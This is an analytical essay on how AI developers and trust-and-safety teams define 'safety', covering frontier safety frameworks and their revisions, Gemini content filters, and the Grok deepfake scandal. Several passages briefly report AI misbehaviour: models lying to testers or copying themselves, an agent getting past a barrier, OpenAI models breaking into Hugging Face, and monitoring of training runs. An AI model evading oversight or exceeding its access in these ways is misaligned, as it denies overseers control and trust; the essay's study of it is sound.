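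A numerical threshold can be hard to check. One of Anthropic's is met if AI doubles the pace of AI progress. The company explains that if developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and their methods become three times as efficient, that is a ninefold gain, so two years' progress in one would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). But applying the threshold also requires estimating how fast progress would have been without the AI's help, which nobody can observe. A threshold can also be easy to check but lenient. xAI's 2025 framework allowed the company to deploy a model that lied less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models say what they believe when they are under pressure.

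The companies also assess their own safety work. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's argument that its older policy gave it a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would have brought expensive safeguards or even a pause. They add that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its progress and decides what to redact from its reports. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must say so publicly, which an outsider could at least check, and it must also stay more protective than the rival and not meaningfully add to the overall risk.

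A larger problem for the argument is that the harms the companies chose are not the easiest to test for. Unfair lending would be near the top of a list made on that basis. A lender could promise that approval rates for equally creditworthy groups will differ by no more than two percentage points, and an auditor with the loan records could check it in a week. Nobody can check a promise about biological weapons so directly, because that would mean letting novices try to make them, so OpenAI uses stand-ins such as questions about laboratory work.

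Developers leave out harms that they consider less severe or less novel, so the case for a limited definition rests on the need to focus attention. That case is fairly strong. A document that can delay a launch ought to be short, and the people who judge a virology test need different skills from those who audit loans. But these reasons support having several policies with separate staff, and they don't justify treating the policy on weapons as if it covered all of safety.

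### "Broadly safe" and human control

Anthropic uses the word in a different limited sense in its constitution for Claude, a public statement of how the model should act and why. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to be "broadly safe", which it explains as "not undermining appropriate human mechanisms to oversee" what AI systems are disposed to do and what they do during the current period of development. This sense covers one cause of harm, a model that resists correction, and sets no minimum for how bad the harm must be.

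Anthropic's stated reason is that its training methods are imperfect. A model may come out with bad values or false beliefs and not know it, so people have to be able to notice the fault and correct it. For the same reason, Anthropic generally ranks being broadly safe above being ethical. A model convinced that its planned replacement will harm users may object and refuse to help with the work, but it must not lie to the people testing it or copy itself to another computer, even if it believes this would be right. If the model is correct, following the rule could allow that harm. Anthropic accepts this because nobody can yet reliably tell a model with good judgement from one that is confidently wrong.

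A Claude model that fed someone's delusion for weeks, or one that scored loans unfairly, could be "broadly safe" in Anthropic's sense the whole time. Anthropic covers such failures elsewhere in the same document, under ethics, avoiding harm and care for the user's wellbeing, where a reader can easily find them. This makes the limited definition hard to object to within the document. It would be easier to object if a salesperson told a hospital that Claude was "broadly safe", because almost anyone would take the phrase to have a wide meaning.

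In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models, with similar priorities. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. Models must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. A tester can check the shutdown requirement by switching a model off halfway through a job. The ban on workarounds would forbid what happened in the agent case, where a model got past a barrier. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

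Both companies want much the same behaviour from their models, but "human control" is the better name for it because it describes the aim. ISO/IEC prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet" for the same reason.

### Where the other harms go

A limited definition does no damage if another policy covers the remaining harms and the developer tells readers so. Anthropic and OpenAI meet the second condition reasonably well. Anthropic writes in its introduction that catastrophic risks "are not the only risks we consider important", and refers readers to its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts. OpenAI states in a footnote on the first page that its other safety work addresses many harms below the cut-off, and it says where it now handles persuasion. Google DeepMind was vaguer when it introduced its framework in May 2024, describing it as a complement to Google's existing responsibility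 and safety practices.

The first condition is more doubtful, because the other policies differ in how binding they are as well as in what they cover. If a model crosses OpenAI's High threshold in biology, the company has promised not to release it without adequate safeguards. In the same document, it offers continued study of emotional wellbeing and bias. That research may well improve the product, but the framework doesn't specify any result that would delay a launch.

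Anthropic's directions have a similar weakness. They lead someone worried about the conversation case to the Usage Policy, which sets rules for people who use Claude. The user in that case may not have broken any of those rules.

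## Trust-and-safety teams and safety as rules for content and use

Trust-and-safety teams were writing and enforcing rules like Anthropic's Usage Policy before chatbots existed. Most people who use AI notice "safety" only when one of these rules stops them from doing something, for example when a chatbot refuses a request.

### From auction fraud to chatbots

In 1999 the auction site eBay announced a "SafeHarbor trust and safety program", according to *Introducing the Journal of Online Trust and Safety*, by Cryst, Grossman and colleagues. The program included customer support and escrow, in which a third party holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive. In 2002 eBay appointed a former federal prosecutor to lead a team called "Rules, Trust and Safety", which tried to spot fraud before the money changed hands. "Trust" meant users' trust in each other and in eBay, and "safety" meant keeping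 users safe.

Early teams at other companies also dealt with fraud, spam and malware. *Introduction to Trust & Safety*, published by the profession's association, TSPA, explains that their work expanded with social media in the mid-2000s, when they began to write content policies and build tools to enforce them. It includes damage to profits among the reasons companies took on this work. Guarna (2026) is more critical in *From the virtual community to “Trust and Safety”*. eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, had wanted users to police each other, while Meg Whitman, who ran the company as it grew, wanted a centrally regulated "well-lit marketplace". Guarna argues that trust and safety reconciled the two approaches by presenting the company's control over its users as protection for them, and that other platforms then adopted the model.

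Cryst and colleagues define the field as the study of how people abuse the internet to cause real harm, often by using products as designed. For example, someone who sends a threat through a messaging app is using the app to send a message. This definition covers deliberate misuse, so it fits the pathogen case, but it fits the conversation case badly because nobody there is abusing anything. On a social network, one user writes the harmful message and another reads it, whereas a chatbot company's own product writes the message and the only user may be the victim.

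A wider definition from the Atlantic Council (2023) included harmful interactions that a product's features foster or intensify, which could describe a chatbot that agrees too readily with a deluded user. But most of the methods that AI companies adopted from social networks were for catching people who break rules. Regulators have also extended the platforms' duties to AI products. Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards* reports that the European Commission put ChatGPT among the services large enough to face extra duties on illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms.

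### How the parts fit together

Suppose a user asks a chatbot which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed. The developer's *usage policy* forbids using the chatbot to hurt people but doesn't mention cleaning products. Staff therefore turn the policy into a list of *harm categories*, such as "dangerous content", with examples of each.

Developers train the model to refuse some requests and answer others in part. If a user asks about mixing cleaning products, a good partial answer would name the products to keep apart but decline to explain how to fill a room with gas. A flat refusal would be worse, since the user is probably about to clean a bathroom.

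Companies next use *classifiers*, separate models that sort text into the harm categories. Google's system checks the prompt first, and the model doesn't answer if the prompt fails. The system then checks any reply and removes the text if the reply fails.

A user who keeps rewording the question about filling a room may eventually get an answer. Account enforcement is meant to respond with a warning, a suspension or a report to the police. It is also the part of trust-and-safety work best placed to notice patterns over several weeks, though these are usually patterns of rule-breaking.

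Age rules restrict some content to adults, so the company must find out which users are children. Digital Watch's *Ofcom probes AI companion chatbot over age checks* reports that Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into whether children could reach pornographic content through a companion chatbot run by the company Novi.

### Safety as a setting

Many businesses build apps on another company's model, and they can often adjust its filters. Google's *Safety settings*, the documentation for businesses that use its Gemini models, lists five categories of text they can choose to block:

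- harassment, which includes threats, bullying and ridicule
- hate speech
- sexually explicit material
- dangerous content, which promotes or enables dangerous activities
- jailbreaks, or prompts written to get past the filters

A classifier rates the probability that a text is unsafe as negligible, low, medium or high, and the business chooses which ratings to block for each category of unsafe content. "Block few" blocks only text rated high, "block some" also blocks text rated medium, and "block most" allows only text rated negligible. The business can also switch a filter off. When a filter blocks something, the app receives the error code "safety".

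These ratings do not measure risk in Guide 51's sense, because the classifier estimates how likely it is that a text belongs in a category, not how likely it is that someone will be hurt. A murder scene in a novel might get a high rating without endangering anyone. Google warns that the ratings ignore severity too, and gives the example of "The robot punched me", which may score higher than "The robot slashed me up" although the second is arguably worse. (Customers of Google's cloud platform can get a separate severity score.)

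Businesses have good reason to want adjustable filters. Suppose an app handles a million messages, of which 100 are dangerous. A classifier that catches 99% of the dangerous messages and wrongly flags 1% of the others would block 99 dangerous messages and 9,999 harmless ones. A children's tutoring company might accept that, but a company that makes violent video games probably wouldn't. Google suggests that game developers may want to allow more "dangerous" dialogue.

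In July 2024, by default, Google still blocked text rated medium or high, but by November 2025 it had stopped doing so for its newer stable models. An earlier version of Google's *Safety settings*, for its older PaLM models, had six categories (derogatory, toxic, sexual, violent, medical and dangerous).

| Version | What the adjustable filters block by default |
|---|---|
| PaLM | text rated medium or high |
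| Gemini, July 2024 | text rated medium or high |
| Gemini, November 2025 | nothing on newer stable models; medium or high on others, apart from election-related content |
| Gemini, October 2026 | nothing on Gemini 2.5 and later, where the filters are off |

The last two rows differ slightly. Under "block none", the app still receives the ratings and can act on them, but with the filter off it receives no ratings.

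Google says the filters are off by default because of "the model's inherent safety". That may well be right, since a model that has learned to refuse bad requests needs less filtering. The default alone doesn't show that Gemini became more dangerous. But a small company that never opens the settings is relying on Google's training and a set of protections that no business can turn off. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* lists child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons among the harms these protections cover.

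The business is responsible for much of the rest. Google's *Safety and content filters* advises it to choose thresholds to suit "your use case and business". Google also tells businesses to test which level minimizes harm to their users, and to make sure that an app with looser filters still follows its Prohibited Use Policy. This division is reasonable, because the tutoring company knows its pupils and Google doesn't. But "safety" here means a setting the customer can choose, and the pupils' parents would have no obvious way to find out what the company chose. The filter categories also wouldn't help the borrower in the lending case, because a model can score loans unfairly without producing any offensive text.

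### Harm that is happening now

Trust-and-safety teams deal with harm to people who already exist and can often be named. A woman is harmed when her former partner posts a faked nude photograph of her, even though the harm doesn't meet a threshold of 50 deaths. The frontier frameworks would leave most cases like this to trust-and-safety teams. In *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*, Shulruff and Menking interviewed 47 trust-and-safety workers and found that a desire to protect users was among their motives.

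A company can also see fairly easily whether its trust-and-safety team is improving, because the work produces daily figures such as the number of reports received, how quickly staff deal with them and how often appeals succeed. A biology filter is harder to assess because nobody can count the pandemics it prevented.

It is harder to tell from the same figures whether users are better off. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that the social network X met targets it had agreed with Ofcom for reviewing reports of suspected hate and terrorist content more quickly, but Ofcom remained concerned about how X handled such material. Meeting a target for speed does not show that reviewers made the right decisions.

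### Single messages and mixed categories

In the conversation case, the harm builds up over weeks. Google describes safety ratings for each prompt and each reply, but none for a user's conversations as a whole. If a user writes that the neighbours are sending coded signals and the chatbot replies "That must be frightening, tell me more", no category on Google's list obviously applies, though three hundred such replies might do serious damage. This is a weakness of common practice rather than of trust and safety itself, since a company could build a classifier that reads whole conversations. The company would first have to add "feeding a delusion" to its list of harms.

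The categories also mix offence with danger. Google's harassment category covers both threats and ridicule, although a threat may put someone in physical danger and ridicule usually won't. Its dangerous-content category combines weapons, illegal goods and self-harm. A charity that runs a support line might want to let people talk freely about self-harm but block everything about weapons, which it can't do with one setting for both. The fixed protections against the worst requests about weapons only partly solve this problem.

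### The charge of censorship

Some critics think that companies use the word "safety" to make control over speech sound respectable. Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund and a frequent critic of content moderation, told Albergotti in 2024 that the "purposeful confusion of terms here is totally absurd". He was speaking soon after Google's Gemini depicted America's founding fathers as Black, and he contrasted the survival of civilization with whether an image generator draws enough Muslim women in headscarves when someone asks for a car mechanic. His complaint in that interview was about the label, and much of it resembles Yudkowsky's argument for separate names. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, went further in January 2026. After the British government threatened action over Grok, he accused it of wanting an excuse for censorship.

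The critics are right that if a company files its rules on rudeness under "safety", anyone who objects to those rules seems to be against safety. Guarna's history of eBay supports the suspicion that companies find this convenient. It also matters that a few developers set rules for what very many people can ask.

The charge of censorship is much weaker against the rest of trust-and-safety work. Blocking fraud is not censorship in any ordinary sense, and neither is refusing to edit a photograph of a real child so that the child appears naked. Google's adjustable filters are also a poor example of censorship, now that they are off unless a business turns them on. The critics would have a better case if they judged each category separately.

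### Grok and the undressed photographs

When Musk launched xAI in 2023, he argued, unlike most developers, that an AI that tried to understand the universe would be safe because it would find humanity interesting and want to keep it around. xAI's 2025 framework was limited to disasters. Neither covers a teenager whose classmates use an AI to make a fake nude image from her photograph, so protecting her was a job for trust and safety.

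In late 2025 and early 2026, people on X, which Musk also controls, found that they could do this by posting a picture and asking Grok to alter it. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok produced at least 23,000 sexual abuse images of children. She cites reporting, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, though Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

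X at first responded by threatening users. According to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), its safety account announced at the start of January that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. This puts all the blame on the user, as if the chatbot were a messaging app. Suspending an account also comes after the picture has been made, whereas in Guide 51 designers first change the product.

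Ofcom opened its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) on 12 January and could fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. X then said it had introduced measures to stop users from editing pictures of people into explicit ones. According to the law firm CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, Ofcom called this a "welcome development" on 15 January but continued its investigation. Ofcom could not investigate illegal images made with the separate Grok service because of how British law applies to chatbots.

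In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that the magazine *Wired* had found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still on Grok's website. In a stock-market filing, SpaceX, which had by then taken over xAI, estimated its legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million. In July, Stanciuc's *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (2026) reported that the Labour MP Jess Asato was seeking a court order for permanent safeguards.

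X and xAI had announced limits on making images. The images that *Wired* found still hosted on the site might have been made before those limits, so they don't prove that the companies broke their promise. The News International cites stronger evidence from Reuters, which found that Grok still produced sexualized images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented.

Ofcom also found that some users who hadn't verified their age could see pornography on X, and X then corrected this. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom narrowed its case on 14 October to X's duties on illegal content and complaints. It then began deciding whether X had broken the law, but had not announced a finding. The European Commission's separate investigation was still open in early December, when an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect.

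A narrow definition played some part in this. Vergnolle found that X had published three annual reports on the risks of its service without mentioning Grok. In them, X treated the protection of minors mostly as a matter of checking ages and controlling access, and in one it classed the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item". Still, such images are among the few things that almost every definition of safety covers, and Google blocks them whatever its customers choose. Vergnolle argues that speed, edginess and market value were the reasons Grok's guardrails were removed or never built. If so, the failure had more to do with what the company was willing to spend and give up than with its definition of safety.

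### Google moves its teams

Google has repeatedly moved staff between its ethics, research and trust-and-safety groups. Jen Gennai, who had earlier worked in trust and safety, founded its Responsible Innovation team in 2018. The team brought together experts in ethics, human rights and racial justice to check whether products had fair results for individuals and society, according to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*. It could therefore consider effects on people who had never used a Google product, such as a borrower.

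In early 2024 Gennai left the team, and most of its staff moved to trust and safety, which was part of the global affairs division. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* reports that employees questioned whether Google could still meet its goal of developing AI responsibly. In April the chief executive, Pichai, told staff in *Building for our AI future* that Google was also moving its research division's Responsible AI teams to Google DeepMind, to be "closer to where the models are built and scaled". He promised clearer accountability, more testing and standard requirements for launching AI features.

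Trust and safety gained a more prominent role at Google. Its vice president, Laurie Richardson, signed the company's report on responsible AI (Google, 2024). The merger looks like what Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend, but a merged team can drop questions about fairness that don't fit a list of forbidden content. Someone outside Google would need to compare product reviews from before and after the merger to know whether this team did.

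In August 2026, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* reported that Google was about to move a responsibility team of roughly 90 people out of DeepMind and into global affairs, closer to its lobbyists. Some people inside the company worried that the team would lose independence and find it harder to spot risks in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also reported fears that it would lose access. The move was planned for early September, so these were predictions, but Pichai's own 2024 argument supports them. If people who look for risks work better near the models, moving them away should make their work harder.

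## Whether public commitments have come to cover less

Outsiders can only guess what will change when a company moves a safety team, but they can compare versions of a published policy. These comparisons show that frontier developers have weakened their promises about severe dangers more often than they have shortened the list of dangers. Anthropic's largest revision mainly changed what the company would do about a danger, not which dangers it counted. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list in 2025, but Google DeepMind added a similar danger the same year. None of these changes hurt the borrower in the lending case, because no framework had covered her.

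### Anthropic's revisions

Anthropic keeps old versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy online, with a note on each revision. Until 2026 the policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which became stricter as models became more capable. ASL-3 safeguards are mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from getting a model's help with chemical or biological weapons.

| Version | Main changes | Kind of change |
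|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | tests every six months instead of three; a wider exception if rivals are careless; no more promise to define ASL-4 in advance | weaker promise |
| 2.1, March 2025 | new threshold for helping states to build weapons; threshold for AI research split in two | wider scope, more detail |
| 2.2, May 2025 | security standard covers fewer kinds of insider | redefinition |
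| 3.0, February 2026 | no commitment to pause; nuclear and radiological weapons removed; sabotage by AI added; regular risk reports | weaker promise, with redefinition in both directions |
| 3.1, April 2026 | clearer threshold for AI research; a statement that the company remains free to pause | clarification |
| 3.2, April 2026 | a company trust can request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | stronger oversight |
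| 3.3, May 2026 | revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | unclear from the company's note |

Anthropic broke a few small promises before it changed them. After finishing a round of tests three days late, it doubled the interval between rounds from three months to six, saying that short deadlines led to rushed work. The first version of its commitments had also called for a margin of safety, so that tests would give warning before a model had scaled up sixfold. In one area Anthropic hadn't designed its tests to provide that margin, and relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Outsiders know about these lapses because the company admitted them. An auditor who checked Anthropic's later conduct against only the revised commitments would find nothing wrong with a five-month gap between tests, though the original limit was three months.

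### Which thieves count

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy changed the ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to protect a model's weights from theft. Weights are the numbers a developer sets during training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters. The old wording explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a foreign government, from the threats the standard covers. The new wording excludes insiders who are either sophisticated or state-compromised. Anthropic counts an insider as sophisticated if they have, or can get, access to systems that process the weights.

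Anthropic made this change on 14 May 2025. Eight days later it announced ASL-3 protections for a new model, Claude Opus 4. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that the company had quietly weakened the standard just before it had to meet it. Nobody outside the company knew how many employees had that kind of access, but Greenblatt guessed it might be a large share of the technical staff. The change could also weaken protection against outsiders, because criminals often break into a company by taking over an employee's account.

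Anthropic called the revision minor. It argued that theft contributes little to the danger from amateur weapon-makers, and that the risks from a model able to do a junior researcher's job don't depend on theft. The first claim is plausible, since an amateur who wants a recipe is more likely to try to trick the chatbot than to steal the model. Greenblatt replied that someone else might steal the weights for commercial reasons and let them spread. The standard also had to be good enough until models reached the next threshold, by which time they would be much more tempting to steal.

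The change is a redefinition, because the standard still required strong protection but against fewer thieves. Whether Anthropic also broke a promise depends on when it could no longer rule out that a model needed ASL-3 security, since its policy required that security from then on. If Anthropic reached that point on 10 May with security that met only the new wording, it would have been in breach for four days, until the wording changed. It would not have been in breach if it reached that point on 16 May. Greenblatt raised the possibility of a breach without claiming to know whether one occurred, and added that Anthropic might have complied by using temporary measures. Greenblatt also thought that most other companies had worse policies.

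### The promise to define ASL-4

The release of Opus 4 started a second argument, because critics could find no definition of ASL-4 in Anthropic's policy. The company had written in September 2023 that it would "commit to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", and it had now reached ASL-3.

An Anthropic employee replied that this was false, because the policy contained a threshold for weapons and another for AI research, and the company had tested Opus 4 against both. A spokesperson said instead that the 2023 text was outdated and that the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The critics answered that the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", the tests that would show a model was getting close to ASL-4, and that the current policy didn't set these out.

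To define a safety level, a company has to say when it applies and what safeguards it requires. The employee was right that Anthropic had said when the level applied, but the company later conceded that it had not defined the safeguards. When it replaced the whole system in February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had intentionally left ASL-4 and higher levels "largely undefined", in the hope of filling them in later.

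This still may not count as a broken promise, because Anthropic had withdrawn it seven months before it fell due. But withdrawing a promise early can let down people who have already relied on it, and it matters whether they are told directly. The 2024 revision left a weaker promise in place, and Anthropic announced the change badly. Its public summary didn't mention the withdrawal, which readers could find only in a separate document marking the edits.

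### The end of the pause

Version 3.0 was a much larger change. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic had previously described the policy as a promise that it would neither train nor release a model that could cause a catastrophe until it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If the safeguards weren't ready, the company would have to stop. The new version removes this language.

Anthropic gives three reasons. First, it had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would alarm governments and rivals into acting together, but the evidence was ambiguous. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can't argue that the risk is low, yet passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial that the company supported gave unclear results, and such trials take so long that better models come out before they end. Second, governments did less than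 it had hoped. Third, no company could build some of the later safeguards alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which says that security strong enough to stop the most capable states is "currently not possible".

Together, the three reasons amount to an argument that a company that paused on its own would fall behind less careful rivals and lose its influence. But they don't all support the same change. If nobody can stop the best-equipped spies, a company shouldn't promise to stop them. A company can always pause, though, however expensive that is. Only the argument about competition supports dropping the promise to pause, and Anthropic already had competitors in 2023. Williams and Freund start from the same premise, that no company can act alone without falling behind, but conclude that Anthropic ought to push harder for regulation that would bind them all.

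The old promise had exceptions, though they were narrower than the new rule. Version 1.0 allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 extended this to any rival that had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. If an expensive safeguard was not ready and no rival was near the threshold, version 2.2 required Anthropic to finish the safeguard or stop, whereas version 3.0 lets it go ahead as long as it explains itself. Williams and Freund describe this as a change of baseline. The company used to start from strict safeguards and relax them if others were lax, but it now starts from looser ones and tightens them if others do, or if it has a clear lead.

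In exchange, Anthropic promised more openness, including a Risk Report every three to six months giving its own view of the overall danger from its models, some of which only its staff use. The company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to hold the company accountable, must approve a report if the decision to go ahead relies partly on how little Anthropic adds to the existing risk. An outside expert must review a report only if the model is extremely capable and Anthropic has blacked out a significant part of the text. A separate outsider checks each year whether the company has followed its main procedures.

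Anthropic also publishes a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of goals it does not regard as binding. It announced in April that it had met two of them within six weeks. One was to launch some ambitious security research projects, which is easier than finishing them. Anthropic then rightly replaced that goal with more detailed ones.

The revision also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy, along with references to cyber operations, which had never been a full category. Williams and Freund found no explanation in the policy for these removals. The revision added a category for AI that uses its access to sensitive systems to sabotage how its successors are trained or used.

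In February, as in May 2025, Anthropic changed a requirement just as it was about to apply. The old policy required an "affirmative case" about the risks of misaligned goals once a model could fully do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February, the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, but said that it was getting harder to be confident. On 24 February, it abolished the threshold and kept only a higher one. However, the company had already published a report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, which served part of the same purpose.

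### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Williams and Freund at first disliked version 3.0 but came to accept it. They had never thought a pause likely, and they point out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. As they see it, the company could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it openly. They prefer the last, because using the exception would have tempted Anthropic to understate how much risk it was adding. They still worry that other companies will back away from their own commitments without issuing similar reports.

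Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (April 2026) that Anthropic was right to be honest but broke promises that people had relied on. Much of the evidence comes from employees' statements rather than the policy's text. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy. Oliver Habryka, another critic, recalls employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company as Ulysses was bound to the mast.

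Anthropic's staff disagree about how much to concede. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, denied that the company was making "any kind of U-turn". Sam Bowman said the company had misjudged what the political environment would be like. Drake Thomas conceded the most, accepting that much of the policy's first version, and many employees' statements about it, made the commitments sound far more "ironclad" than they proved to be. Thomas called this poor judgement that deserves criticism, but also maintained that Anthropic follows whatever its published policy says at the time, and that the early versions never made clear what a "commitment" was.

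No one in this exchange showed that Anthropic trained or released a model in violation of the pause clause while it was in force. By the text alone, version 3.0 weakened the promise without breaking it. The spoken assurances are harder to excuse. Someone who tells a job applicant "we will pause", without adding "unless we change the policy", has made a separate promise that a revision clause on page 20 doesn't cancel. thezvi cited a list of people who may have relied on such assurances, including safety-minded recruits and officials who were considering stricter rules. Thomas accepted that the policy played some part in recruitment but doubted that it had made regulation less likely.

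Thomas also disclosed that staff could read early discussions of something like version 3.0 in January 2025. For about thirteen months, the public relied on a commitment that people inside the company were already considering replacing. A company can't publish every internal debate, but it could mark a clause as "under review".

### OpenAI's frameworks

The first Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023), published that December, tracked four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models acting autonomously. A model reached the highest level for persuasion if it could convince "almost anyone" to act against their natural interests. The April 2025 version stopped tracking persuasion and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research topics. OpenAI announced the change to persuasion and gave its reasons, so the redefinition was open. thezvi used OpenAI's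 own model o3 to assess the reasoning. The output called the argument "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended putting persuasion back, at least as a research topic.

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report that OpenAI would now deal with persuasion through its terms of service. The 2023 framework restricted what OpenAI could release, whereas terms of service mainly restrict what users can do. If a model became dangerously persuasive, a propagandist who used it would break the rules, but OpenAI could sell it without breaking any.

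Goldman and Kahn also contrast the new version with an earlier rule against releasing any model above "medium" risk, which makes the change sound larger than it was. The old rule applied to the risk left after safeguards, so OpenAI could release a "high" risk model if its safeguards brought the score down to medium. The new version lets it release a highly capable model once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. In practice the two rules might often allow the same releases, but OpenAI no longer has to grade the remaining risk on a published scale, and its committee only has to be satisfied that the safeguards are sufficient.

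The 2025 framework also introduced the clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival is careless. The clause weakens OpenAI's promise but doesn't change which dangers it covers. Like the exception in Anthropic's version 2.0, it applies only after a rival acts, and it is stricter than Anthropic's present position. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) adds that the company would rely more on automated tests to keep up with faster product development, but would still use tests run by people.

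Some of the revision expanded what the commitments cover. ailabwatch says that the 2023 version had one "extremely frustrating" sentence on alignment, while the new one prominently addresses misaligned models that only OpenAI's staff use. The agent case happened at that stage of development.

### A rewrite with no result yet

After its models broke into Hugging Face in 2026, OpenAI extended its safeguards before it rewrote the framework. It had previously monitored the internal uses and training runs that it considered riskiest, but not every run in which a model could use tools. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as a model called Sol. If the monitoring system flags a serious breach and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to stop the run. The monitoring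 adds about a fifth to the computing power used by the activity it watches.

The old framework still had some force that summer. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited it as a reason for slowing work on Astra. It is less certain who was applying it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes, saying the team remains. If the report is right, OpenAI became less able to keep its written promise without changing the text, so comparing versions of the framework would not reveal the change.

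OpenAI announced a rewrite in August, and on 28 September it said it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, describes safeguards at each stage, from isolated research environments to monitoring after release. It is an overview of current practice rather than a new edition of the framework. Until OpenAI publishes a new edition, it will be unclear whether the company will restore persuasion, keep the clause on rivals, or make the new monitoring a lasting commitment.

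### A model that was "not frontier" and a missing word

On 14 April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's safety evaluations. The company told TechCrunch it would not publish one because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". The next day, when it announced the new framework, it promised to keep publishing its findings with each frontier release.

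OpenAI kept that promise as worded, since it released a more capable model, o3, the same week. But the company decides which of its models are frontier, so it also decides which systems the promise covers. Limiting the promise to frontier models makes sense for the pathogen case, where danger rises with ability. It makes less sense for the conversation case, because a cheaper model that thousands of businesses put into their apps can reinforce a delusion just as well as the best one.

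The change to OpenAI's mission statement also attracted attention, but it is weaker evidence. In earlier filings with the US tax authorities, the company said that it aimed to build AI that "safely benefits humanity", without being constrained by a need to make money. Its filing for 2024 drops both "safely" and the reference to money, and gives the aim as ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". However, OpenAI's charter had used almost the same wording, without "safely", since 2018, and the April 2025 framework follows the mission with a commitment to "safely developing and deploying" AI. No one could have used the old sentence to stop a release. Its removal is evidence of how the company wants to present itself, and the loss of the clause about money may be stronger evidence of this than the loss of "safely".

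### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind has expanded the list of dangers in its framework, which it published in May 2024 and revised in February and September 2025. The September revision added harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. Google was less reliable about reporting. In the spring of 2025, it released its most capable model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, weeks before publishing a safety report, although it had promised such reports in a 2023 agreement with the White House. The company said the release was "experimental", a label that, like "not a frontier model", took the model outside the promise.

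Meta had no earlier list to shorten when it published its first framework in February 2025. xAI issued a draft the same month and promised a revised version within three months, but didn't publish it until August, about three months late.

The easiest breach to verify is a company's failure to publish a safety framework at all. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish one before the next summit, in February 2025, and four more joined later. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the evaluation group METR, 12 of the 20 had done so, which leaves eight that had not. Critics have focused far more on Anthropic's footnotes than on these eight companies, perhaps because detailed promises give them more to check. One reader told thezvi that it was distressing to see people punish Anthropic for breaking promises more than they punish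 OpenAI for not taking safety seriously.

### Grades

Outside groups have begun to score the companies, and the best known of these efforts is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. A panel of experts grades each company in six areas, from current harms to existential safety, using public documents and survey answers that the institute collects from the companies. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers got grades around D. No company scored above a D on existential safety.

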